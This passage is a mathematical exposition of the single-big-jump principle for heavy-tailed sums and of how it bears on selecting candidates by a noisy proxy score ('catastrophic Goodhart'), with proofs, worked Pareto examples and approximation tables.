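# The single-big-jump principle and selection by a proxy score with heavy-tailed error

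## Scores, errors and the tails of distributions

The single-big-jump principle is a result in probability theory about sums of independent random quantities with heavy enough tails (roughly, values far above the average are rare but not extremely rare). When such a sum is unusually large, the cause is almost always one extreme term, and hardly ever many terms that are each a little high. The theory goes back to V. P. Chistyakov's work in 1964. Goldie and Klüppelberg, in *Subexponential Distributions*, trace its growth during the 1970s through insurance, queueing and branching processes, where a single huge claim or very long job can determine what happens to the whole system.

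The same mathematics applies to choosing by a score. Suppose a foundation has a thousand research proposals and money for one. A reviewer scores each proposal by estimating how good the research will be, and the foundation funds the one with the highest score. If one proposal scores far above the rest, it may be exceptionally good, it may be ordinary but have benefited from an exceptionally large error in its favour, or it may be some of both. Which explanation is most likely depends on how often errors of each size occur.

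Write V for a candidate's value, meaning whatever the selector really wants from it, and X for the error, the amount by which the score misses the value. The proxy score U, the number that decides the ranking, is then

U = V + X.

V and X are independent unless stated otherwise, so knowing how good a candidate is gives no information about the error in its score. In *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas apply this model to a variant of the foundation's problem, in which someone draws random 10,000-bit documents and keeps only those that a human judge rates very highly as plans for AI alignment research. They regard independence as a strong assumption and expect real cases to violate it, for example because ambitious plans tend to vary more in value and to be harder to judge.

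The error can be positive or negative. Only its variation between candidates matters, because a constant bias does not change the ranking. For example, a reviewer who gives every proposal two extra points leaves their order the same. The selector can either accept every candidate that scores above a threshold or draw N candidates and keep the top scorer, which is called best of N.

### How fast a tail falls

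The tail function describes how likely large errors are. For each x, it gives the probability Pr(X > x) that a quantity X exceeds x. This probability falls towards zero as x rises, and the definitions below all concern how fast it falls.

We classify tails by comparing them with exponentials e^(−λx), where λ > 0. An exponential falls by the same fraction over each unit of x, so if it halves between 10 and 11, it also halves between 100 and 101. A distribution is light-tailed if its tail function falls at least as fast as some exponential, and heavy-tailed if its tail function falls more slowly than every exponential, however small the rate λ. *An Introduction to Heavy-Tailed and Subexponential Distributions* (Foss, Korshunov and Zachary, 2013) gives an equivalent condition, that X is heavy-tailed exactly when the mean of e^(λX) is infinite for every λ > 0. Heavy tails need a separate theory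 because the Chernoff bound, the standard way to bound the chance of a large sum, requires this mean to be finite for some λ > 0.

In *The Fundamentals of Heavy Tails*, Nair, Wierman and Zwart concede that using the exponential distribution to separate heavy tails from light ones can look arbitrary at first. They defend the choice because distributions on either side of the line behave differently and require different mathematics. They also compare income with height, noting that one is much more likely to meet a person with ten times the average income than a person of ten times the average height.

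These definitions concern only the limit of large x, which makes them awkward to apply to real scores with a bounded range. If value and score both lie between 0 and 10, the error cannot exceed 10, so it is light-tailed however it is distributed within that range.

For many heavy-tailed distributions, Pr(X > x) is roughly proportional to x⁻ᵃ when x is large. The exponent a is the tail index, and a smaller index means a heavier tail. With a = 3, doubling x cuts the tail probability to an eighth, whether x goes from 10 to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The mean of a positive quantity with such a tail is finite only if a is above 1, and the variance only if a is above 2. Nair and colleagues cite the sizes of computer files as data that suggest infinite variance. They report that the index for stock returns tends to lie between 2 and 4, so the variance is finite but the mean of the fourth power is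 not.

### Long-tailed and subexponential distributions

Heavy-tailedness alone is too loose for most proofs, and mathematicians usually work with something narrower. A distribution is long-tailed if, for every fixed y > 0,

Pr(X > x + y) / Pr(X > x) → 1 as x → ∞.

In words, once the quantity has passed a high enough level, it will almost certainly exceed that level by at least y. Nair and colleagues give the example of waiting for a reply to an email. Most replies come quickly, but after a month of silence the sender can expect to wait much longer, perhaps forever. For a tail of x⁻³ and y = 1, this probability is 0.75 at x = 10 and 0.97 at x = 100. For an exponential distribution with mean 1 it is 0.37 at every level, and for a normal distribution it falls towards zero as x increases.

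Subexponentiality is about adding. Take two independent copies, X₁ and X₂, of a positive quantity X. Its distribution is subexponential if

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > x) / Pr(X > x) → 2 as x → ∞.

The limit can't be lower than 2, because the sum exceeds x whenever either copy does. When x is large, the chance that at least one copy exceeds x is close to 2 Pr(X > x), since the chance that both do is negligible. For a subexponential distribution the limit is exactly 2, so cases where neither copy exceeds x but their sum does contribute almost nothing to the total probability. For the exponential distribution with mean 1, by contrast, the ratio is 1 + x, which grows without limit. Goldie and Klüppelberg give an equivalent definition, which is the single-big-jump principle in its simplest form: for any fixed number of terms from 2 upwards, the ratio of the chance that the sum exceeds x to the chance that the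 largest term exceeds x tends to 1.

When errors can be negative, the limit of 2 is not enough on its own, so Foss and colleagues also require the distribution to be long-tailed.

Every subexponential distribution is long-tailed, and every long-tailed distribution is heavy-tailed. The converses are false, though for positive quantities the gap is small. Foss and colleagues show that a heavy-tailed distribution is subexponential if the ratio above converges to any limit, and they call heavy-tailed distributions that fail this test pathological. That may be slightly too strong, since the well-known St Petersburg game fails the test. The game's prize is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Its tail function stays between 1/x and 2/x, which is very heavy, but halves at each power of two, so the distribution is not long-tailed and therefore not subexponential.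 Among smooth distributions in common use, though, the heavy-tailed ones are also subexponential.

The term "subexponential" has two meanings, and no distribution satisfies both. In the literature on heavy tails, it describes a tail that falls more slowly than any exponential. In high-dimensional statistics, and in the machine learning theory that draws on it, a "sub-exponential" variable (often hyphenated) is a light-tailed one, for which Pr(|X| > x) is at most 2e^(−cx) for some positive c. Normal variables and their squares are sub-exponential in this second sense. The meaning of "heavy-tailed" also varies, since some authors reserve it for distributions with infinite variance, which excludes a tail of x⁻³.

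### Where the familiar distributions stand

The table lists the distributions from lightest tail to heaviest, except that a Student-t and a Pareto distribution with the same index have equally heavy tails up to a constant factor.

| Distribution | Tail for large x, up to scale and slower factors | Class | Finite moments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | e^(−x²/2) | light-tailed | all |
| Exponential | e^(−x) | light-tailed, on the boundary | all |
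| Weibull with shape k below 1 (stretched exponential) | e^(−xᵏ) | subexponential, no tail index | all |
| Lognormal | e^(−(ln x)²/2σ²) | subexponential, no tail index | all |
| Student-t with ν degrees of freedom | x^(−ν) | subexponential, tail index ν | orders below ν |
| Pareto | x⁻ᵃ | subexponential, tail index a | orders below a |

The Weibull distribution is heavy-tailed when its shape parameter is below 1, exponential when it equals 1, and light-tailed when it is above 1. The heavy-tailed Weibull and the lognormal have tails that fall faster than every power of x but more slowly than every exponential. The Student-t distribution has heavy tails on both sides, so it suits errors that can be large in either direction. It approaches the normal distribution as its degrees of freedom, ν, increase, and with ν = 1 it is the Cauchy distribution, which has no mean.

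Simple operations can turn light tails into heavy ones. The exponential function turns a normal variable into a lognormal one and an exponential variable into a Pareto one, and the square of an exponential variable is Weibull with shape 1/2. Multiplication alone can be enough, since, as Foss and colleagues point out, the product of two independent exponential variables is heavy-tailed, and so is the product of three independent normal ones. Several modest misjudgements can therefore give an error a heavy tail if they multiply instead of adding up.

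Heavy-tailed distributions are hard to tell apart in data. A power law is a straight line on a log-log plot, and many people look for one that way, but Nair and colleagues warn that a lognormal distribution with a large σ looks almost as straight.

### A value of 0 or 1

A small example makes the foundation's question calculable. Let a candidate's value be 0 or 1 with equal odds, as if each proposal either works or does not. Let the error follow a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and tail index 3, so that

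Pr(X > x) = x⁻³ for x ≥ 1.

Every candidate gets at least one undeserved point, but this doesn't affect the ranking because they all get it. The error has mean 1.5 and variance 0.75, and the value has mean 0.5 and variance 0.25. The two are independent, so their variances add and the score has variance 1. The covariance of score and value equals the variance of the value, 0.25. Dividing it by the two standard deviations, 1 and 0.5, gives a correlation of 0.5.

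The heavy-tailed error can be compared with two light-tailed errors, one exponential and one normal, that have the same variance of 0.75. The correlation between score and value is 0.5 in all three cases, so correlation alone gives no reason to prefer one to another. The errors differ in how often they are extreme. The next table gives the chance that each error exceeds its own mean by more than a given number of standard deviations (one is about 0.87 points).

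| Distance above the mean | Pareto, index 3 | Exponential | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations | 1 in 34 | 1 in 20 | 1 in 44 |
| 5 standard deviations | 1 in 198 | 1 in 403 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 10 standard deviations | 1 in 1,049 | 1 in 59,874 | about 1 in 10²³ |

The exponential error exceeds two standard deviations more often than the Pareto error does. But the Pareto error is 57 times as likely as the exponential to exceed ten standard deviations, a level the normal error never reaches in practice. This difference would be hard to detect from a few dozen scored candidates.

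### Mostly error, or no better than average

The complaint that a candidate "only won through error" can mean that most of the winner's score is error, or it can mean that the winner is no more valuable than a candidate picked at random. Kwa and Thomas keep these apart. They describe cases in which a high score consists almost entirely of error or almost entirely of value, and they reserve the name catastrophic Goodhart for the outcome in which, as far as value goes, the selector might as well not have selected. (The name comes from Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.)

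When value is either 0 or 1, every very high score is trivially mostly error. A score of 20 contains at least 19 points of error, whether the errors are Pareto, exponential or normal. The foundation cares whether the remaining point is value or more error, and that cannot be judged from the size of the score without a calculation. A candidate picked at random has an expected value of 0.5, and a selector who could see value directly would nearly always get 1.

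The winner's score can also be almost entirely value even when the winner is hardly better than the other candidates. This happens, for example, if every candidate is worth very nearly 100 and the errors are a few points.

For selection by a threshold t, catastrophic Goodhart means that

E[V | U > t] → E[V] as t → ∞,

where the left side is the expected value of a candidate whose score exceeds t. For best of N, it means that the winner's expected value tends to E[V] as N grows. In the example, E[V] is 0.5.

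## Why one term carries an unusually large sum

A proxy score is the sum of value and error, and the error may itself be a sum. For example, a reviewer might misjudge a proposal's cost, its novelty and the skill of its applicants. The single-big-jump principle describes how much each term contributes when the total is very large. Its simplest version assumes that the terms are independent and have the same distribution. Value and error usually have different distributions, but a similar argument applies.

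### Two terms and a moving cut-off

Let X₁ and X₂ be independent copies of X, and write T(x) for the tail function Pr(X > x). Foss and colleagues choose a cut-off h, no greater than x/2, and divide the event X₁ + X₂ > x into three cases:

- X₂ is at most h, so X₁ has to supply more than x − h.
- X₁ is at most h, so X₂ has to supply more than x − h.
- Both terms exceed h.

These cases don't overlap, and they cover every way the sum can exceed x. If neither term exceeded h, the sum would be at most 2h, which is no more than x.

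The difficulty is choosing h. If h is fixed at 5, each term has a fixed chance of exceeding it, so the case where both exceed h keeps a fixed share of the total probability however large x becomes. If h is x/2, X₁ may only have to reach x/2, which for many distributions is far more likely than reaching x.

Foss and colleagues therefore let the cut-off depend on x. Their h(x) grows without limit, but so slowly that moving the threshold by h(x) hardly changes the tail:

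T(x − h(x)) / T(x) → 1 and T(x + h(x)) / T(x) → 1 as x → ∞.

Every long-tailed distribution has such a cut-off. Long-tailedness means that the relative change in T(x) from any fixed shift in x shrinks to zero as x grows, so for each whole number n there is a level xₙ beyond which a shift of up to n changes T by at most a fraction 1/n. We can then define the cut-off by setting h(x) equal to n between xₙ and xₙ₊₁. Because this cut-off grows with x, proofs can take a single limit instead of sending x to infinity with the cut-off fixed and then sending the cut-off to infinity.

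The cut-off h(x) can be larger when the tail is heavier. For a power-law tail, h(x) can be any function that grows more slowly than x, such as √x. For a lognormal tail it must grow more slowly than x/ln x, and for a Weibull tail with shape k below 1, more slowly than x¹⁻ᵏ. If T(x) = x⁻³, x = 10,000 and h = 100, for example, lowering the threshold from 10,000 to 9,900 raises the tail probability by only 3%, yet a single term exceeds 100 once in a million draws.

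The case where X₂ is at most h is now easy to bound from both sides. If the sum exceeds x, then X₁ exceeds x − h, so the probability of this case is at most T(x − h). In the other direction, the sum is sure to exceed x if X₂ lies between −h and h and X₁ exceeds x + h. The probability is therefore at least

Pr(−h < X₂ ≤ h) · T(x + h).

The first factor tends to 1 because h grows without limit, and the second is close to T(x) because h grows slowly. The upper bound is also close to T(x), so the probability of this case is too. By symmetry, the same holds for the case where X₁ is at most h, and the two cases together contribute about 2T(x). The lower bound allows for negative terms because errors can be negative.

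That leaves the case where both terms exceed h. If their sum exceeds x, at least one of them exceeds x/2, while the other still exceeds h. So the probability is at most

2 · T(x/2) · T(h).

For a power-law tail with index a, T(x/2) is 2ᵃ times T(x), so the bound becomes 2ᵃ⁺¹ · T(h) · T(x). Since 2ᵃ⁺¹ is constant (16 when a = 3) and T(h) tends to zero, the probability of this case becomes negligible compared with T(x). Halving the size that one term must reach multiplies its probability by only 2ᵃ, which is not enough to offset the low probability of a second unusual term.

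For lognormal and stretched exponential tails, T(x/2)/T(x) grows without limit, so this bound is too crude. The conclusion still holds, but proving it takes a finer argument, given below for one stretched exponential. Foss and colleagues prove that a long-tailed distribution is subexponential exactly when the chance that both terms exceed h(x) and sum to more than x is negligible compared with T(x). Long-tailedness is therefore enough to handle the cases with one large term, while subexponentiality also requires that a large sum rarely comes from two moderately large terms.

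### Several terms and the largest of them

To add a third term, treat X₁ + X₂ as a single quantity whose tail is close to 2T(x), and split the event again. Either X₃ is large, with probability about T(x), or X₁ + X₂ is large, with probability about 2T(x), and the chance that both are moderately large is again negligible. Repeating the step gives, for any fixed m,

Pr(X₁ + … + Xₘ > x) / T(x) → m as x → ∞.

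The largest term has the same limit. It stays at or below x only if all m terms do, so

Pr(max > x) = 1 − (1 − T(x))ᵐ ≈ m · T(x),

where the error in the approximation is of order T(x)² and soon stops mattering. The sum and its largest term are therefore equally likely to exceed x in the limit. If the terms can't be negative, the sum exceeds x whenever the largest term does. Nair and colleagues use this to restate the result as a conditional probability: given that the sum exceeds x, the chance that a single term exceeds x on its own tends to 1.

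When terms can be negative, a large maximum no longer guarantees a large sum, but the ratio between the probabilities that the sum and the maximum exceed a threshold still approaches 1 as the threshold rises. The Cauchy distribution allows an exact check, because the sum of two independent standard Cauchy variables has the same distribution as twice one of them. The chance that the sum exceeds 20 therefore equals the chance that a given variable exceeds 10, which is 3.17%. The chance that the larger of the two exceeds 20 is 3.16%, and twice the chance that a given variable exceeds 20 is 3.18%.

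If a reviewer's error is the sum of ten independent, subexponential misjudgements, a huge error almost always comes from one huge misjudgement rather than from being slightly too generous on all ten counts.

### What happens to the other terms

The principle also describes the terms that did not jump. Armendáriz and Loulakis (2009), in *Conditional Distribution of Heavy Tailed Random Variables on Large Deviations*, worked out the joint distribution of all the terms given that their sum exceeds x. For subexponential terms, the following recipe reproduces it almost exactly when x is large:

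1. Pick one of the m positions at random, each with chance 1/m.
2. Draw the term in that position from the distribution of X given X > x.
3. Draw the other m − 1 terms independently from the ordinary distribution of X.

"Almost exactly" here means that the recipe gives every event concerning the m terms a probability close to its true probability given the large sum. The greatest difference between the two probabilities, over all such events, tends to zero.

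One of their two proofs compares the weights that conditioning and the recipe give each outcome. Conditioning on the sum exceeding x gives a weight of 1/Pr(sum > x) to every outcome whose sum exceeds x, and zero to all others. The recipe gives each outcome a weight of K/(m · T(x)), where K is the number of terms above x. By the result for m terms, the ratio of the two denominators tends to 1 as x grows. When the sum exceeds x, K is almost always 1, because the sum rarely exceeds x without a term above x, and two such terms are rarer still. The two sets of weights are therefore nearly equal when x is large.

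So an extreme total barely changes the distribution of the remaining terms. The second-largest term behaves like the largest term of an ordinary sample of m − 1, the third-largest like the second-largest of such a sample, and so on. If the same holds when the terms are value and error, and error is the very large one, then value keeps the distribution it has among unselected candidates, which is how catastrophic Goodhart can occur.

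How far the large term exceeds the threshold x depends on the tail. With a power-law tail of index a, the term exceeds (1 + u)x with a probability close to (1 + u)⁻ᵃ. For a = 3, it is more than twice the threshold in about one case out of eight. With a lognormal or stretched exponential tail, the excess over x is approximately exponential and becomes small compared with x as x grows.

If we know only that the sum exceeds a threshold x, the large term is nearly independent of the small ones. If we learn instead that the sum is close to a specific number s, the small terms still look ordinary, under a slightly stronger regularity condition that most distributions in practical use satisfy. But the large term now depends on them, because it must be close to s minus their sum.

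### A Pareto sum above 20

Suppose two independent terms have the Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and index 3, so that T(x) = x⁻³. The chance that a particular term exceeds 20 is 1 in 8,000, so by the principle, the probability that the sum exceeds 20 is about 2 in 8,000, or 1 in 4,000. The chance that both terms exceed 10 is (1/1,000)², or one in a million. A sum above 20 is therefore about 250 times as likely to come from one term above 20 as from two terms above 10, even when cases that meet both conditions are counted in both.

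For the exact probability we can put the cut-off at 10, half the threshold. Goldie and Klüppelberg split the event at x/2 in this way for power-law tails in general, where T(x/2)/T(x) stays bounded. Either one term lies between 1 and 10 and the other makes up the difference, or both exceed 10:

Pr(X₁ + X₂ > 20) = 2 ∫₁¹⁰ 3y⁻⁴ (20 − y)⁻³ dy + 10⁻⁶ ≈ 0.000320.

Here 3y⁻⁴ is the density of the smaller term, and (20 − y)⁻³ is the chance that the other term exceeds 20 − y. The result is 1 in 3,127, so the true probability is 28% higher than the approximation.

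Most of the gap arises because the ordinary term also adds to the sum. It averages 1.5, so the large term only has to reach about 18.5. Twice the chance that a single term exceeds 18.5 is 1 in 3,166, within about 1% of the exact answer. The Cauchy example had almost no gap because its ordinary term is as likely to subtract from the sum as to add to it.

Among sums above 20, 78% contain a term that exceeds 20 by itself, and in 99.7% exactly one term exceeds 10. The smaller term behaves much like an unselected one, as the conditional result predicts. It is at most 2 in 84% of these sums, compared with 87.5% of draws for an unselected term. Describing these sums as one large term plus one ordinary term is therefore already accurate, even though the formula for the total probability is off by more than a quarter.

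### Catastrophes and conspiracies

Nair and colleagues call the heavy-tailed pattern a catastrophe and contrast it with a conspiracy, in which many terms are each somewhat larger than usual. In their example, a professor records the heights and Twitter follower counts of about fifty students and finds both totals surprisingly large. The height total is probably large because many students are a little taller than average, perhaps because the basketball team has enrolled, while the total of half a million followers probably comes mostly from one celebrity in the class.

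Their real-world example is deaths from earthquakes. They cite estimates of 320,627 deaths worldwide in 2010, about 316,000 of them from the earthquake in Haiti, and 22,053 in 2011, of which 20,896 were from the earthquake off Tōhoku in Japan. A single earthquake accounts for about 99% of the deaths in 2010 and 95% in 2011, though these two years were picked for their high death tolls and so don't prove anything about the tail of the distribution.

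Formally, a conspiracy means that Pr(max > x) becomes negligible compared with Pr(sum > x) as x grows. For example, the sum of two independent standard normal terms exceeds 6 about once in 90,000 draws, more than 5,000 times as often as at least one of the terms does. Given that the sum equals s, each term is normal with mean s/2 and standard deviation 0.71, however large s is, so a sum of 20 almost certainly comes from two terms near 10.

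Exponential terms conspire in this formal sense too, but they don't share equally. If both have mean 1, the joint density at the split (y, s − y) is

e^(−y) · e^(−(s − y)) = e^(−s),

which does not depend on y. Every way of dividing the sum is equally likely, so X₁ is uniform between 0 and s. The table compares the three distributions when the sum is exactly 20.

| Distribution of both terms | Typical division of the sum | Chance that one term supplies over 90% of it |
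|---|---|---|
| Pareto, minimum 1, index 3 | one large, one ordinary | 82% |
| Exponential, mean 1 | uniform | 20% |
| Standard normal | nearly equal | about 1 in 10²⁹ |

The equal division that normal terms show is common among light-tailed distributions. *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017) describes it as folklore that, when m light-tailed terms add up to a large x, each is of the order of x/m. Broniatowski and Cao (2013), in *Light tails*, start from a similar result for a class of light-tailed distributions. If the average of many terms exceeds a level that itself grows without limit, all the terms concentrate around that level. Exponential terms are a boundary case. If many of them have mean 1 but their average comes out at 2, they behave roughly like independent exponential terms with mean 2, so they remain quite unequal, though no single one accounts for the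 total.

### The curvature behind the split

The shape of the density explains all three patterns. Write the density of each term as f(y) = e^(−g(y)), so that g is the negative log density and a larger g means a less likely value. Given that two independent terms sum to s, the density of the split (y, s − y) is proportional to

e^(−[g(y) + g(s − y)]).

The most likely split of s minimizes g(y) + g(s − y). If g curves upwards, this is the midpoint. If g is a straight line, every split is equally likely. If g curves downwards, the midpoint is the least likely split, and the most likely splits are at the ends, where one term makes up nearly all of s.

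For a standard normal term, the negative log density g(y) is y²/2 plus a constant. Ignoring the constants, which are the same for every split, two terms of 10 give a total of 100, while 20 and 0 give 200, so the equal split has e¹⁰⁰ times the density. For the Pareto terms, g(y) is 4 ln y plus a constant, which rises more slowly as y grows. Two terms of 10 give 18.4, while 1 and 19 give 11.8, so the lopsided split has 767 times the density.

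The Weibull family contains all three patterns. Its tail function is e^(−xᵏ), so one given term exceeds x with probability e^(−xᵏ), while both exceed x/2 with probability

e^(−2(x/2)ᵏ) = e^(−2¹⁻ᵏ · xᵏ).

When k is above 1, the factor 2¹⁻ᵏ is below 1, so two half-sized terms are more likely than one full-sized term. When k is below 1, the factor is above 1 and one full-sized term is more likely. At k = 1, the exponential case, the two are equally likely. Nair and colleagues turn this comparison into a proof for k above 1. They show that, for any fixed share above one half, the chance that one term supplies more than that share of a large sum becomes negligible compared with the chance of the large sum itself.

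Curvature also completes the proof for stretched exponential tails, where the simple bound failed. For k = 1/2, the square root curves downwards, so if both terms are at least h, √y + √(x − y) is smallest when one of them equals h. The sum is therefore at least √h + √(x − h). Since √(x − h) is nearly √x, each such split is at most about e^(−√h) times as likely as a single jump. The range of possible splits is shorter than x, so their combined probability is at most about x · e^(−√h) · T(x). With h = x^0.4, which grows slowly enough for this distribution, x · e^(−√h) tends to zero.

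Lehtomaa (2015) proves a version of the curvature argument in *A note on limiting behaviour of constrained sums of two variables*. He considers two non-negative terms with a smooth density, and assumes that the conditional density of the fraction X₁/s vanishes at every point strictly between 0 and 1/2. When s is large, this fraction is then close to 0 or 1 if g curves downwards for all large y, and close to 1/2 if g curves upwards for all large y.

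The gamma distribution shows why he needs it. Its density is proportional to y^(c−1) e^(−y), and the proportions in which two such terms split their sum have the same distribution whatever the size of the sum. With c = 1/2, which describes the square of a normal variable up to scale, g curves downwards, so lopsided splits are favoured. One term supplies more than 90% of the sum 41% of the time. That figure is the same for a sum of 20 and a sum of 20 million, so a single term doesn't become more likely to dominate as the sum grows.

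### Light tails with one big jump

Lehtomaa's theorem implies that a light-tailed distribution can still produce large sums with one dominant term. His example has a density proportional to e^(−x−√x). When two such terms add up to a large sum s, the −x parts total −s however the sum is split, so they don't affect which splits are likely. The −√x parts do, and they make it most likely that one term is close to s and the other close to 0. Changing the sign of the square root, to e^(−x+√x), gives a heavier tail but makes an equal split the most likely. Knowing which of two tails falls faster is therefore not enough to tell which distribution produces sums with a dominant term.

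The light-tailed example does violate the other half of the principle, because its smaller term doesn't look ordinary. An unselected term has a mean of about 0.65, but given a huge sum, the smaller term's density becomes proportional to e^(−√y), which has a mean of 6. The smaller term is larger than usual because the −x parts, which normally keep a term small, cancelled out of the split. With subexponential terms, this distortion disappears as the sum grows.

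Mathematicians do not agree on which of these behaviours to call a single big jump. Lehtomaa notes that some authors use the term whenever one term of the sum dominates, while others reserve it for subexponential distributions or generalisations of them. *On the structure of a class of distributions* (2014) uses a broad definition, which requires that one term dominates and that the second-largest does not grow with the sum. This definition covers some light-tailed distributions. The narrower sense is more useful for selection by a score, because whether the winning candidate's value is ordinary matters at least as much as whether its error is large.

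### From branching processes to physics

Chistyakov proved in a 1964 work on branching processes, which model populations whose members reproduce at random, that the limit for two terms implies the limit for any fixed number of terms. According to Goldie and Klüppelberg, Embrechts and Goldie showed in 1980 that the definitions through the sum and through the largest term are equivalent. Armendáriz and Loulakis credit classical work by Heyde and Nagaev with showing that a large deviation of a heavy-tailed sum is typically due to one very large term.

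Much of the early research used analytic methods, which gave the probability of a rare event without describing how it came about. Goldie and Klüppelberg describe a later turn towards questions such as how an insurer's ruin happens, given that it happens. Foss and colleagues build their textbook's proofs around the single big jump for a similar reason, hoping to make subexponentiality less mysterious. In 2022, *Quantitative bounds for large deviations of heavy tailed random variables* estimated the error in the limiting formula.

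*Single-big-jump principle in physical modeling* (2019) also applies the principle to a model of laser cooling and to Lévy walks, in which a particle occasionally makes very long moves. The paper reformulates the principle to allow for correlations, memory and physical limits on step size, which can occur in such systems.

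## How large a sum must be before one term dominates

The single-big-jump principle is a limit result, so it doesn't specify how large a sum must be before one term dominates. A sum that large might occur once in a hundred draws or only once in a trillion, depending on the tail and the number of terms.

For a fixed number of terms m, the principle gives the approximation

Pr(sum > x) ≈ m · T(x),

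which can be called the one-jump approximation. To compare its accuracy across distributions, *Aggregation of Risks and Asymptotic independence* (2008) recommends using thresholds that are equally improbable instead of numerically equal. A sum of 28 is unremarkable for some distributions and very rare for others. The table follows this advice for sums of two terms. Each entry is the true probability divided by the approximation, with the threshold x in brackets.

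| One-jump approximation | Pareto, minimum 1, index 3 | Lognormal, σ = 1 | Stretched exponential, k = 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.45 (5.8) | 1.52 (13) | 1.23 (28) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.19 (27) | 1.18 (49) | 1.15 (98) |
| 1 in a million | 1.04 (126) | 1.07 (133) | 1.10 (211) |
| 1 in a trillion | 1.0004 (12,599) | 1.01 (1,249) | 1.04 (802) |

At 1 in 100, the approximation is worst for the Pareto distribution, which has the heaviest tail. At 1 in 10,000, it is about equally good for all three distributions, and beyond that it improves much faster for the Pareto. Between 1 in a million and 1 in a trillion, the error falls by a factor of about 100 for the Pareto terms, about 7 for the lognormal terms and less than 2.5 for the stretched exponential terms.

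One term can dominate even where the formula is inaccurate, as with the Pareto sums above 20 in the previous section. In the second row, about 85% of the sums above the threshold contain a term that exceeds it on its own, for each distribution, and in many of the others the larger term is only slightly below the threshold. When two stretched exponential terms add up to exactly 98, one of them supplies more than 90% of the total in 88% of cases, compared with 70% of cases when they add up to exactly 28.

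### What the other terms add

Most of the error has the same source as in the earlier Pareto example, where the ordinary term also added to the sum. An identity that Asmussen and Kroese (2004), in *Improved algorithms for rare event simulation with heavy tails*, use for simulation makes this explicit. Since each of the m terms is equally likely to be the largest, Pr(sum > x) is m times the chance that the sum exceeds x and the last term is the largest. Suppose the first m − 1 terms add up to R and the largest of them is M. The last term then has to exceed both M and x − R, so

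Pr(sum > x) = m · E[T(max(M, x − R))].

When x is large, x − R is nearly always the larger threshold. R averages (m − 1)μ, where μ is the mean of one term, so a natural correction is to subtract that amount from x and use m · T(x − (m − 1)μ). In the 1-in-10,000 row, this cuts the error from 19% to under 1% for the Pareto terms, from 18% to 3% for the lognormal ones and from 15% to 4% for the stretched exponential ones. Most of the remaining error comes from the variation in R. The tail function is curved, so an unusually large R raises the probability by more than an equally unusual small R lowers it.

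The same correction explains the different speeds of convergence. *Second order subexponential distributions with finite mean* (2010) cites a result by Omey that, under suitable conditions on the density f, the error for two terms is close to 2μf(x). As a fraction of the approximation, this error is μf(x)/T(x). For the Pareto terms, it equals 4.5/x, which shrinks quickly as events get rarer because x has to grow so much to reach them. For the stretched exponential terms, it equals 1/√x. If the approximate probability is p, then √x is ln(2/p), so halving this part of the error means going from sums that occur once in a million draws to sums that occur once in two trillion.

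Hult, Juneja and Murthy (2016), in *Exact and efficient simulation of tail probabilities of heavy-tailed infinite series*, simulate a sum of Pareto terms with index 4, where the nth term is multiplied by 0.9ⁿ, so later terms matter less. For a threshold of 200, the one-jump approximation gives a probability of 1.19 in a billion, while their simulation gives 1.49 in a billion. The terms other than the large one add about 11 on average, and lowering the threshold to 189 brings the approximation almost exactly to the simulated value.

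Banks use this approximation, which they call the single-loss approximation, to estimate how large a year's losses could be. Its usual correction adds the mean loss once for each loss other than the largest. *Percentiles of sums of heavy-tailed random variables* (Hernández, Tejero and colleagues, 2012) tested the approximation and several refinements on sums that typically had 100 or more terms. The approximations were more accurate at higher percentiles and less accurate with more terms. The usual correction becomes inaccurate when the mean depends on rare, very large losses, as it does for a Pareto tail with an index just above 1. Hernández and colleagues avoid this by averaging only over losses no larger than the largest one.

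Adding corrections improves accuracy only up to a point. Hernández and colleagues found that accuracy deteriorated after the first few. Albrecher, Hipp and Kortschak, in *Higher-order expansions for compound distributions and ruin probabilities with subexponential claims*, explain that for lognormal and heavy-tailed Weibull terms the series of corrections diverges at any fixed threshold. They also report that, at smaller thresholds, accuracy depends heavily on cases where the sum exceeds x but no term exceeds x/2. These cases become negligible as x tends to infinity.

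### Many terms and the normal curve

So far m has been fixed while x grew. When a score adds up a hundred independent parts with finite variance, the total is approximately normal near its mean by the central limit theorem, even if the parts have heavy tails. Further from the mean, the heavy tails determine how likely a large total is.

Let x now be the amount by which the total exceeds its mean, and σ the standard deviation of one term. Berger, Birkner and Yuan (2024), in *Collective vs. individual behaviour for sums of i.i.d. random variables*, quote a formula due to Nagaev for power-law tails with index a above 2:

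Pr(total exceeds its mean by x) ≈ Q(x / (σ√m)) + m · T(x),

where Q(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds t. (The formula also needs a mild condition on the lower tail.) The first part covers totals in which many terms are slightly high, and the second covers totals with one jump.

The boundary is where the two parts are equal. Measure the excess in standard deviations of the total, so that x = tσ√m. The normal part then falls roughly like e^(−t²/2), while the jump part is roughly m · (t√m)⁻ᵃ. Ignoring constants and powers of t, the two match when

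e^(−t²/2) = m^(1 − a/2), which gives t = √((a − 2) ln m).

For a sum of m terms with tail exponent a, one term begins to dominate when the sum exceeds its mean by √((a − 2) m ln m) standard deviations of a single term. For a = 3 and m = 100, this is about 21 standard deviations of a single term, or 2.1 standard deviations of the sum.

The next table applies Nagaev's formula to a hundred Pareto terms with minimum 1 and index 3. Their total has mean 150 and standard deviation 8.7. Each term has mean 1.5, so a single term has to reach 1.5 + x to raise the total x above its mean by itself.

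| Excess, in standard deviations of the total | Normal part | One-jump part |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 67 |
| 3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 208 |
| 4 | 1 in 31,574 | 1 in 472 |
| 5 | 1 in 3.5 million | 1 in 899 |
| 10 | about 1 in 10²³ | 1 in 6,839 |

The two columns cross at about 2.3 standard deviations, slightly above the derived value of 2.1 because the derivation dropped the slower factors. Around that level, some large totals come from a jump and others from many small contributions. At 4 standard deviations, nearly all come from a jump. The figures are rough for m = 100. The other 99 terms fluctuate by about 8.7, a quarter of the excess at 4 standard deviations, so the true probability there is somewhat higher than the table's figure.

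The boundary moves out slowly as terms are added. With a = 3, it is at 3.0 standard deviations of the total for 10,000 terms and 3.7 for a million. A lighter tail moves it further out. With a = 10 and a hundred terms, it is at 6.1 standard deviations, where the normal probability is below one in a billion, so for most purposes one would observe only the normal curve.

### How far out other tails have to go

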